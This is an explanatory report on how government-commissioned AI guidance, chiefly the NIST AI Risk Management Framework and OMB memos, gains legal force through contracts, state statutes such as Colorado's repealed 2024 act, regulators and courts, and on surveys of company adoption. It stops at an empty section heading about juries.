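# Do government-commissioned AI reports become binding standards or practice?

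## How a government report can become binding

Government-commissioned AI reports are those that a law, a head of government or an agency has ordered from officials or outside experts. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to handling AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The White House also sends departments instructions on their own use of AI, agencies pay scientific academies for studies, and presidents and governors appoint expert panels.

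Most of these documents are guidance, official advice about good practice that carries no penalty of its own. A document becomes binding only when somebody can impose a consequence for ignoring it, such as a fine, a lost contract, a lawsuit or an order to stop. Report writers almost never have that power, so a report gains force when it is used by someone who does, such as a legislator, purchasing officer, regulator or judge.

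### Four kinds of document

Congress ordered the AI RMF in a statute, now in the U.S. Code, that gave NIST two years from January 2021 to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" with companies and other agencies. The statute barred NIST from requiring particular technology products. Guidance that a legislature orders from a standards agency typically takes this form. The framework binds nobody by itself, because NIST does not regulate companies and cannot fine them.

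NIST's computer security documents become compulsory for federal agencies only when somebody outside NIST requires their use. NIST submits each security standard to the Secretary of Commerce with a recommendation on how far to make it "compulsory and binding", in the wording of the U.S. Code. The Secretary then decides, subject to the President's direction, and agencies may not waive the resulting standards. NIST also publishes many security guides that never go through the Secretary. Agencies have to follow those only because White House policy requires it, as NIST explained in a footnote to its old compliance page, and they have some latitude in how they do so. The Secretary has not made the AI RMF compulsory, and NIST released it as a "guidance document for voluntary use".

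The White House policy comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the spending and management of federal departments. Agencies have to obey OMB memos. The current one on AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, but not AI inside national security systems. It governs only agencies' own use of AI and, in OMB's words, "does not create rights or obligations for the public". So it puts no duty on companies, and a person harmed when an agency ignores it has no claim under the memo itself. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), by legal scholars, calls such memos "intermediate instruments", tools for turning broad principles into structures and procedures that officials can act on.

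OMB has power over agencies, but less than "binding" suggests. When OMB drafted its first full AI memo, commenters asked it to withhold budget approval from agencies that failed to comply. In its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB listed the statutes that let it order agencies to stop using non-compliant AI, but declined to "precommit" to budget penalties. Memos are also easy to undo. OMB issued this one in March 2024, then rescinded and replaced it in April 2025 under a new president.

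Studies that an agency buys from outside experts do not bind anyone, including the agency. For example, the U.S. Code lets NIST contract with the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, for "advice and studies", but imposes no duty to act on the results.

Panels appointed by a president or an agency have slightly more formal standing. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits them to a function that is "advisory only" and leaves every decision to the official concerned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015), such committees may not create policy or issue regulations. However, the act does require a response to presidential panels. Within a year of a panel's public report, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction.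 Committees created by the National Academy of Sciences fall outside the act's definition, so their reports do not trigger this requirement.

### Five routes to force

A government report can gain force through an order to agencies, a clause in a contract, a statute that names or copies it, a demand from a regulator or licensing authority, or a court's view of what reasonable care involves. These routes differ considerably in whom they reach. Take the practice of testing an AI system before use, which each route could affect differently. Almost everyone who writes about AI risk recommends it, but a company that ignores the recommendation in a NIST guide breaks no rule.

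OMB ordered federal agencies to test what it calls high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* reports that the tests must simulate the results agencies expect in the real world, and that agencies must plan for the risks they find. If they cannot mitigate the risks, they must stop using the system. The order binds agencies, so a vendor may lose a customer but has broken no rule.

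A report can become binding through a contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers "must insert" the clause when they buy AI, and one of its definitions cites an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo on purchasing. According to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, GSA could benchmark and test the contractor's system itself. OMB told agencies to test, whereas the draft clause would make companies submit to testing. Industry objected, and GSA published a heavily revised version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes that version as setting terms for prime contractors, the companies that hold the contract directly.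 These companies could lose the contract, a penalty that doesn't affect companies that sell nothing to the government.

A statute can give a government report legal force by naming it or copying its text. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, Texas gives companies that comply with the AI RMF or another recognized framework an affirmative defense, meaning a ground that defeats or limits a claim against them if they prove it. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would set more detailed testing conditions. They would protect a developer from product liability suits if it tested and audited its system in line with industry best practices and filed a data sheet with the state attorney general. The data sheet would have to include the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Under laws of this type, a company that skips the tests commits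 no offense but loses the protection if it is sued. A legislature can also make the tests mandatory, and the state can then pursue a company that skips them even if it has harmed no one.

A government report can become binding when a regulator or licensing authority demands that companies follow it. Drug and device makers face testing requirements from the Food and Drug Administration, and aircraft makers face certification by the Federal Aviation Administration. A manufacturer that has not done the required testing cannot sell its product at all, which is a heavier consequence than most fines and applies before any accident happens. These powers cover AI when it is part of a product the agency already regulates, such as a medical device.

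Violating a license condition can also help prove negligence in a lawsuit. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a 2022 Michigan case in which an electric utility's failure to comply with an Army Corps of Engineers permit helped establish negligence per se, the doctrine under which breaking a safety law itself proves carelessness. The private industry standards in the same case counted only as evidence.

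**A court's view of reasonable care.** Someone injured by an untested system can sue for negligence, and the court then asks whether the company met the standard of care, meaning whether it behaved as a reasonable company would have. Guidance enters as evidence of that standard, usually through expert witnesses. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent because a whole trade may lag behind the available precautions. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors also skip testing.

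A defendant could not be sure of winning by showing that it followed NIST, either. Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 court decisions that discuss industry standards and found that compliance is almost never conclusive, while noncompliance is rarely enough alone. They found the cases through keyword searches and used ChatGPT to help identify patterns and draft that part of the article, so their sample is a better guide to which arguments are made than to how often each one wins. Individual cases are still consistent with their findings. In 1926, a New York court refused to let a jury infer negligence merely from a practitioner's lack of a medical license, because nothing connected the missing license to the injury. A plaintiff who objects to a missing test would presumably have to show that the test would have mattered. In 2023, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that manufacturers defending a product's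 design against a strict liability claim may not even tell the jury that they complied with government or industry standards.

Fryc writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. The two decisions cited for the general negligence rule are a 2000 case against a South Carolina school district and a 2012 case against a cruise line, and neither involved AI. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts and regulators have adopted few AI standards so far. Litigation therefore looks like a plausible but so far hardly used way for AI guidance to become binding.

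### Four levels of uptake

A document's legal force may not match its actual effect, since a company may closely follow a voluntary guide while an agency neglects a compulsory memo. It helps to check both whether a document became binding and whether people followed it.

| Level | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Someone cites the document | A speech, hearing, policy paper or footnote |
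| Formally adopted | An organization commits itself to the document, or a government writes it into a rule | A signed policy, contract, regulation or statute |
| Put into practice | People do their work differently | Dated test results, decisions that changed because of them, lists of the systems covered |
| Enforced | Someone with power imposes a consequence | A fine, a terminated contract, a judgment, a system that an agency had to switch off |

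Most claims of success don't separate adoption from practice. At a House hearing, the chief executive of Moveworks, an AI company, said that NIST's AI guidance contains "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow", as News From The States reported. This is a mention of the guidance, and it may also describe the company's practice accurately, but a chief executive's testimony doesn't establish that. Paperwork can mislead in the same way. *Preparing for High-Risk AI Uses, California Deadlines, and Federal Interest*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, lists records that a company should keep to show that it applies the AI RMF, starting with the charter of a risk committee. A charter shows that a committee exists, but the log of a test that delayed a launch would be stronger evidence of practice.

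Government practice is better documented. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, so outsiders can at least see which systems an agency thinks the rules cover. However, agencies write these reports themselves. Records of exceptions can be more informative than records of compliance, and in 2024 OMB required agencies to publish a summary of every waiver they granted, with the justification.

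Documents do not always move through these levels in order. A judge can hold a company to a guide that the company never adopted, and a legislature can adopt a framework that no prosecutor ever uses.

### The problem of attribution

Suppose a government report recommends testing before deployment, and two years later a state passes a law requiring it. The report may have caused the law, but the legislators may equally have copied another state, followed the European Union, listened to an industry lobbyist or reacted to an accident in the news.

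Influence can also run from industry to government. When Congress ordered NIST to develop the AI RMF, it told the agency to incorporate "industry best practices". A company whose practices match the framework may therefore have contributed them rather than adopted them from NIST.

Citation is the most direct evidence of a report's influence, and it is strongest when it has legal effect, as when a statute makes compliance with a named framework a defense. A reference in a preamble may be only a formality. Matching text is the next best evidence, provided the wording is distinctive. Many documents in the field recommend testing, so a shared recommendation to test means little, but a long list of the same items in the same order is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even then, the copying may be indirect. Fryc finds that the AI bills now before state legislatures take much of their language from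 earlier bills and laws, so if ten bills share a sentence, one might have borrowed it from a report and the other nine from another state's bill or law.

Legislative history (committee reports, successive drafts and sponsors' statements) can show which of these happened. OMB's reply to comments on its first AI memo is an unusually good example of similar evidence from an agency. OMB received 208 submissions on the draft and explained which suggestions changed the final text (the publication of waivers, a new section on sharing code) and which it rejected. OMB has an interest in appearing responsive, but readers can check its account against the draft and final memos.

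Timing is mostly useful for ruling out a report's influence on a rule. A rule that predates a report cannot have come from it unless a draft was circulating, and OMB's draft was public for almost five months before the final memo. When the dates do fit, a common cause may still explain the similarity. In 2024 OMB ordered agencies to test risky AI in realistic conditions and to stop using systems that did not comply. In 2025 a new administration rescinded that memo and issued another with much the same two orders. The new officials probably kept what their predecessors had written, but both memos also respond to the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directed OMB to instruct agencies on their use of AI, so the statute may explain some of the continuity.

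## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework inside companies

A voluntary guide can change how companies work if enough of them follow it. The AI RMF is probably the best American test of this, since NIST wrote it for any organization that builds or uses AI.

### Where the two documents came from

NIST developed the framework under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts before releasing the framework on January 26, 2023. Companies therefore had many chances to get their existing practices into the text, which makes it harder to attribute those practices to the framework.

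In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, which told the Commerce Department to have NIST adapt the framework to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. NIST did so in a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled the Generative AI Profile. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Profile was never legally binding, so this did not change its legal status, and it remains available through NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject.

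### What NIST asks companies to do

NIST divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants an AI model to help decide who gets a loan. Under "govern", the bank decides who is responsible for AI risk, how much risk it will accept and which policies apply. Under "map", it works out what the model is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests and monitors the model, for example for errors that affect one group of applicants more than others. Under "manage", it decides which problems to tackle first and how to handle them, which may mean switching the model off. Governing is continuous and covers the whole organization, while the bank can do the other three separately for each system.

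NIST divides the functions into categories and subcategories, most of which describe a desired outcome. One is that mechanisms "are in place to inventory AI systems", but NIST doesn't specify how complete the inventory has to be. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that companies can't be certified for following the framework. Accredited bodies can certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

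A separate NIST Playbook suggests many actions, but NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". *United States*, a 2024 briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, still advises companies to go through the Playbook action by action. For each one, the company should record whether the action is relevant and why, list what it already does, and then fill the gaps. On this reading, compliance is largely a matter of documenting reasons, and a company could reject many of the actions and still have a respectable record.

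The Profile adds twelve risk areas. NIST offers one way of grouping them:

- Faults of the model or its parts: confident false statements ("confabulation"), dangerous or hateful content, leaks of private data, harmful bias, and poorly vetted components from suppliers.
- Misuse and unhealthy use by people: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, disinformation, abusive sexual imagery, and users' over-reliance on the system or emotional attachment to it.
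- Effects on society: environmental costs and harm to intellectual property.

Dhiman counts more than 200 suggested actions below these. Their coverage is uneven, partly because the public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST also left out what it called speculative risks from more advanced future systems. In July 2024, it judged that language models gave would-be biological attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. NIST's main page lists no later edition.

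A few of the actions are clearly meant for the developers of the most capable models. NIST suggests that, before building such a model, they write a plan for testing it periodically for dangerous weapons or hacking capabilities, and that they have a plan for halting development if the risk becomes unacceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies for testing models for such capabilities in 2023, months before the Profile came out, so the Profile can't have been the source of those policies and may well have drawn on them.

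### One action, followed through

Action GV-4.3-002 is fairly concrete by the Profile's standards. NIST suggests that organizations decide the minimum information a report of a generative AI incident should include, and gives nine examples: a system ID, a title, the reporter, the system or source, "data reported" (possibly a slip for "date reported"), the date of the incident, a description, the impacts and the stakeholders affected.

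An insurer's chatbot might tell a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't. To have followed the action, the insurer needs three things in place.

The insurer needs a control, which is what auditors call a rule or mechanism that somebody can check. For example, any employee who learns of a false or harmful answer must file a report within two working days, and nobody may close a report with empty fields. NIST supplies the fields, but the insurer has to set the deadline, ban empty fields and decide what counts as an incident. A wrong answer about flood cover presumably counts, but a rude one may not.

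The completed report is the record. The nine incident fields don't include the version of the underlying model, so the insurer would do well to link the system ID to its inventory of AI systems, where NIST separately suggests noting the version. Without the version, nobody can tell six months later whether a model update fixed the problem. The insurer also has to decide how long to keep the reports, because NIST's suggested retention policy covers test history and methods for tracing content but not incident reports.

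Somebody then has to be responsible for the action. NIST tags it with broad tasks such as "Governance and Oversight" but names no job. Other suggested actions in the Profile include setting up roles for communicating incidents and reviewing the organization's response afterward. The insurer might have the chatbot's product manager receive the reports and a risk officer review them each quarter. One of the two needs the authority to take the chatbot offline, or a quick route to somebody who has it. Otherwise the insurer will collect reports of flood-cover mistakes while the chatbot keeps making them.

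An auditor who wanted evidence of practice would ask for the last ten reports and check whether anyone changed the chatbot because of them.

Companies can also buy or borrow much of this work. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of ready-made controls, publishes tables matching the Profile to its own controls. For example, NIST suggests aligning generative AI with privacy, copyright and intellectual property laws. In the catalogue's 2026 edition, *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* matches this suggestion to control CPL-01. In the 2025 mapping's wording, that control requires mechanisms to identify and implement relevant legal and contractual controls, and doesn't mention AI. The catalogue lists the two only as overlapping, but a company in a hurry could point to a control it has had for years and mark the AI action as done.

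NIST seems to regard incident handling as unfinished. In May 2026 it brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and academia to discuss it. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November notice of the workshop report, lists clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 White House order told agencies to use in place of AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*.) Our insurer would immediately face the question of who is responsible for what if it had rented its chatbot's model from another company.

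### How many companies use it

NIST does not certify companies, so any adoption figure has to come from asking them. Figures for large companies circulate without the sample or survey question behind them, and they deserve no weight until someone produces both. Scholarly writing can also be imprecise about adoption. Dhiman, for example, calls the framework "widely adopted" without giving a number.

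Surveys with a known source measure at least three different things, and the shares fall steeply from one to the next.

In a survey by the audit software vendor AuditBoard, 86% of respondents said their organization was aware of current or upcoming AI regulations. AuditBoard also reports that many were familiar with the NIST framework, but doesn't give a percentage. The company sells compliance tools, so it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about regulation.

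The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that 33% of respondents cited the AI RMF as a regulatory influence in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 was cited by 36%, and the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, by 60%. The AI RMF was a new entry that year, so there is no earlier figure to compare. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy profession's main association, the IAPP, traces at least some of the index's company data to a McKinsey survey.

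A third is a respectable share for a document that carries no penalties, but "influence" is a broad category. It could cover both a bank that rebuilt its approval process around the framework's four functions and a firm where a lawyer once shared the document with colleagues. The top-ranked instrument carries heavy fines, which suggests that penalties increase influence.

Other surveys ask whether a company has any AI governance framework at all, from NIST or elsewhere. *The AI Governance Gap*, from the American Arbitration Association's research institute (AAA-ICDR), surveyed 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organizations with revenues of at least $100 million. Nearly nine in ten had a formal framework, and about one in five said that it worked. The software company OneTrust and the publisher ISMG asked a similar question in different words. PPC Land's *Most companies run GenAI,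 almost none can control it, report finds* reports that 15% had a centrally defined and fully operational framework, 40% had defined one but not systematically put it into operation, 30% left the matter to individual business units, and 15% had nothing formal. The two surveys agree better than one might expect, with around 85 to 90% having something in place and 15 to 20% thinking that it works.

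The best evidence on practice comes from a survey that asked about a specific capability. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals worldwide (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Only 12% said their organization had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56% did not know how long a halt would take in a security incident. The survey question about shutdown happens to be close to one of the Profile's actions, which calls for protocols to ensure that a company can deactivate a generative AI system when necessary.

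The 12% is a better measure of practice than any share of companies with "a framework", because a respondent has to know of both a document and a test to be counted. Still, an auditor may not know what the engineers have rehearsed, and a company that runs shutdown drills may have taken the idea from ordinary disaster planning. ISACA's finding is weak evidence that NIST caused anything, but it suggests that a large majority of organizations have not done something NIST recommended two years earlier.

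Academic research on practitioners is consistent with this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that practitioners know more about responsible AI than they used to, that the work has become more routine and professional, and that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation. However, practitioners still lack training and organizational support, and the tools often don't fit their products or workflows.

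The review covers responsible AI in general, so it can't isolate the effect of NIST. Its evidence is also mostly what practitioners say about their work, since 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues want policymakers to use the signal that anticipated regulation sends, because companies build up their capacity when they expect rules. If so, some of the framework's apparent influence may come from companies preparing for laws that they think will resemble it.

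### A simulated lender

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, a July 2026 preprint, Simons and Broniatowski tried to find where the process fails when a company knows the framework and fills in the forms but still doesn't reduce its risks. In their stress test, a language model, GPT-5.5, played employees of a consumer lender who had to apply the AI RMF to a problem.

They varied the employee's role, the type of AI and the problem. The employee was a top executive, the head of a business line, a middle manager or the owner of the system. The AI was either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model "copilot" that helps staff assess applications. The problem was a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, or staff coming to rely too much on the tool. They ran each of the 24 combinations five times,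 which produced 120 written answers. A language model then scored every answer against a fixed rubric.

Under the rubric, an answer showed governance value if the work it described would help the organization notice a problem, decide what to do about it or correct it. It showed risk reduction only if it also described a concrete mechanism that would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe.

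All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role and for turning the framework into suitable local tasks. Only 57 reached governance value, and 22 of those reached risk reduction. Governance value varied greatly with rank: all 30 answers from top executives achieved it, against 18 of 30 from business-line heads, 6 from middle managers and 3 from system owners. Risk reduction varied with the type of AI.

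| Answers that reached the full mark | Loan-scoring model | Language-model copilot |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fits the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the second pattern to how easily each risk can be measured and corrected. A scoring model has thresholds, validation results and error rates, and a bank already has routines for acting on them. The copilot's risk comes from how staff come to rely on it, which is harder to measure and correct. None of the 20 answers about over-reliance on the copilot reached risk reduction.

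The study shows that a well-informed reader can turn NIST's text into sensible tasks, and it offers a plausible account of where those tasks get stuck. As Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge, it can't show what real employees do. "Risk reduction" in the study means that one model judged another model's essay convincing on the point, with no loans or applicants involved.

Two features of the design also weaken the headline results. The finding about rank is partly built in, because the rubric gave full marks for governance value only to answers that connected the problem to someone with authority, and top executives already have it. Simons and Broniatowski therefore read the result as evidence about who holds power, not as a sign that executives reason better. The second problem seems more serious to me than to them. Every simulated employee received the framework, so the study can't compare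 them with employees who had no framework or a different one. Both the 22 successes and the 98 failures might have happened without the NIST framework.

Simons and Broniatowski, whose work drew on an institute that NIST co-funds, argue that the test is conservative because the simulated staff knew their organization unusually well and still got stuck. That argument is reasonable for problems of understanding but less convincing for problems of authority, because a real middle manager can go to an executive in person, which a model answering one prompt can't do. The next step is to repeat the exercise with real teams, as they propose, and to give some of the teams no framework.

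### The revision

While companies were working out how to use the framework, the White House told NIST, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. More than a year later NIST had not published the revised version, and in the summer of 2026 its websites still carried undated notices that it was in progress. NIST has kept extending the framework in the meantime, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

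The deletions may be small. By NIST's description, the instruction concerns the AI RMF itself, and the four functions don't depend on any of the three topics. The Profile would be harder to revise if NIST decides to bring it into line, because two of its twelve risk areas, information integrity and environmental impacts, deal directly with misinformation and the environment. NIST also applied the information integrity label to routine tasks, such as deciding who periodically reviews incident monitoring and keeping a history of tests. Cutting everything under that label would remove actions that have little to do with the political dispute.

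Companies and publishers of control catalogues will have to check controls built around the 2023 text against the revised version. Some state laws also name the framework, so a change in NIST's wording might alter what a company has to do to benefit from those laws.

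## The NIST framework in state law and in court

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to write the AI RMF into a broad AI law, but the legislature removed the framework in 2026, before any company had to comply. Texas and Montana passed narrower laws that refer to outside frameworks, and legislators elsewhere have proposed more. Even where no statute mentions the AI RMF, a lawyer can try to show it to a jury as evidence of what a careful company does.

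### What Colorado asked of companies

The 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, dealt with discrimination by high-risk AI, meaning systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, or are a substantial factor in making those decisions. The duty to manage risk fell on deployers (companies that use such a system) rather than on the developers who build it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and urged industry leaders to help "fine tune" it before it took effect.

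The act, as the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed it, required deployers to run a program for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination. The program had to be "reasonable considering" a recognized framework, the company's size and complexity, what its AI systems did, and the amount and sensitivity of the data they processed. The framework could be the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general picked. Companies with fewer than fifty employees could skip the program if they didn't train the system on their own data and met other conditions.

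Fryc describes this as a program that had to align with the AI RMF or something similar, but the statute's wording was looser. A company that followed only half of NIST's suggestions could have argued that this was reasonable for a business of its size, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court otherwise.

The act was stricter about its affirmative defense. To use it, a company had to discover and fix the violation itself, through user feedback, an internal review, or adversarial testing as NIST defines it. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that the act accepted. The company had the burden of proof.

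It is unclear what compliance with the AI RMF would have meant, because NIST does not certify anyone. The act let the attorney general write rules on this question. StateScoop (2026) reported that in April 2026 he told a court he would not write any until the legislative session ended. By the end of the session, the legislature had voted to repeal the provision.

Both the program and the defense referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, so NIST's pending revision could have changed Colorado's requirements without a vote in Colorado.

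### One complaint under the 2024 act

Suppose the act had taken effect and a warehouse company with 2,000 employees used an AI system to rank job applicants. A 58-year-old forklift driver who never got an interview suspects the system marks down older applicants and complains to the attorney general.

The attorney general could start by demanding the company's risk program, which the company would have ninety days to hand over. If it had no program, it would have broken the law, and the attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the system was biased or that the driver was a good candidate. A mandate like this puts pressure on every company it covers, including the many that nobody ever complains about.

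If the company did have a program, and had also done the impact assessments and sent the notices that the act required, it would benefit from a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. To do that, the attorney general would need evidence of carelessness, such as an email in which a manager noticed the age gap and told colleagues to ignore it.

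If the attorney general proved that the company had violated the law by skipping its yearly impact assessment, the company could still try the affirmative defense. It would have to show that its own review had found the missing assessment, that it had since done one, and that it otherwise complied with both NIST and ISO. The company has the burden of proof under this defense, whereas the attorney general has it under the presumption. The company would therefore lose if its records were thin, even if its staff had done everything NIST suggests.

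The act gave individuals no right to sue over violations, and the company could use the presumption and the defense only against the attorney general. If the driver sued, the case would have to rely on ordinary anti-discrimination law, where the company's NIST paperwork would be evidence at most.

### How the provisions disappeared

Pressure to change the act began as soon as Polis signed it. The legislature tried twice to reform it and failed, and the second attempt produced only a delay, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). In a special session in August 2025, lawmakers moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

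In October 2025 Polis set up a working group to find a solution. He did so on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). The group released its proposal in mid-March 2026. Fryc notes that the proposal removed the references to external standards.

On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists its grounds as free speech, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may burden interstate trade. xAI argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views.

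The federal government joined the case two weeks later. This was its first move against a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. The Justice Department alleged that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

All three parties then asked the court for a pause. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the request and barred the attorney general from investigating or prosecuting violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement the legislature passed in the same session. It doesn't address whether the act was constitutional.

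The replacement came within three weeks. Legislative leaders introduced Senate Bill 26-189 in the last days of the session, both houses passed it by large majorities, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, so the 2024 act never took effect.

The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but it can't explain why the working group dropped the NIST provisions, because the group did so weeks before xAI sued. The plaintiffs also mainly challenged the duty to prevent discrimination, not the choice of framework.

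News From The States reported that Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) puts more weight on the criticism that the 2024 act was complex and burdensome, a worry Polis had expressed when he signed it. These explanations are hard to separate, since the industry presumably spent much of its money making that criticism.

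Colorado seems to have dropped the NIST provisions because it dropped the duty they supported. Under the 2024 act, companies owed consumers reasonable care, a vague duty that the framework helped clarify. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no such duty, requires no risk program, and does not mention NIST or ISO. Instead, a company must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within thirty days, let them correct wrong data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable.

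A company doesn't need a risk framework to send a letter within thirty days. Shook, Hardy & Bacon similarly argue that losing the affirmative defense matters less than it appears because the new obligations are clearer.

One part of the old defense remains, though it no longer involves NIST. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing if he thinks the company can fix it.

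Enforcement will probably be light at first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time position. When the department published draft rules on October 6, 2026, it said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement doesn't bind future enforcement decisions, and asks for a twelve-month delay. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules.

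The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the April court order may still prevent its enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that xAI had to file its motion by June 11, but the order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the state's rules. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was pending and enforcement still suspended. If the attorney general adopts the rules in late December, the act will probably take effect with nobody able to enforce it.

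The 2024 act may still have changed how some companies operate. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks that many had adopted procedures ahead of the June deadline and now have to decide whether to keep them voluntarily. Any that do will have put a risk framework into practice because of a law that never bound them. The firm gives no count, so its claim that many companies did this is an informed guess.

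### Other states

Texas encourages companies to follow a recognized framework but does not require it. According to Fryc, the 2025 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act gives developers and deployers that follow one an affirmative defense. The defense helps only a company that faces a claim under the act, so the strength of the incentive depends on how often the state is likely to sue.

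Montana's Senate Bill 212 requires deployers that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers external standards. Because the framework only has to consider those standards, a power company could presumably comply by reading NIST's document and recording its reasons for rejecting much of it. California and New York require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to disclose how they handle outside standards.

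Fryc also reviewed bills that were pending while Colorado's revision was still a proposal. Each bill usually uses only one of the devices in the 2024 Colorado act.

| Bill | Device | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2157 | Presumption | Presume that a company conforms to the statute if it follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 |
| New York S 1169 | Mandate | Require a risk policy that conforms to the AI RMF or to a standard the attorney general designates |
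| Illinois SB 3312 and HB 4799 | Mandate | Require a framework that incorporates or considers external standards for frontier models |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590 | Defense | Protect companies from product liability suits if they build external standards into their work |

The Washington and New York bills follow a model that Colorado has since abandoned. New York's would be stricter than the original because a company's policy would have to "conform" to the NIST framework, not just be reasonable in light of it. Washington's would be more generous because a company could earn a presumption that it complied with the law by following a guide that sets no threshold for compliance, and the state would then have to show that the company had broken the law anyway.

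The Illinois frontier bills are weaker evidence of NIST's influence. Fryc points out that bills of this type don't name NIST or ISO, and refer instead to national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The AI RMF would be one of several candidates, and a large developer could cite practices it had helped establish. These two bills would also require that the same standards be considered in any later amendments and rules, so industry practice could shape the law for years after the bills pass.

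### The framework in front of a jury

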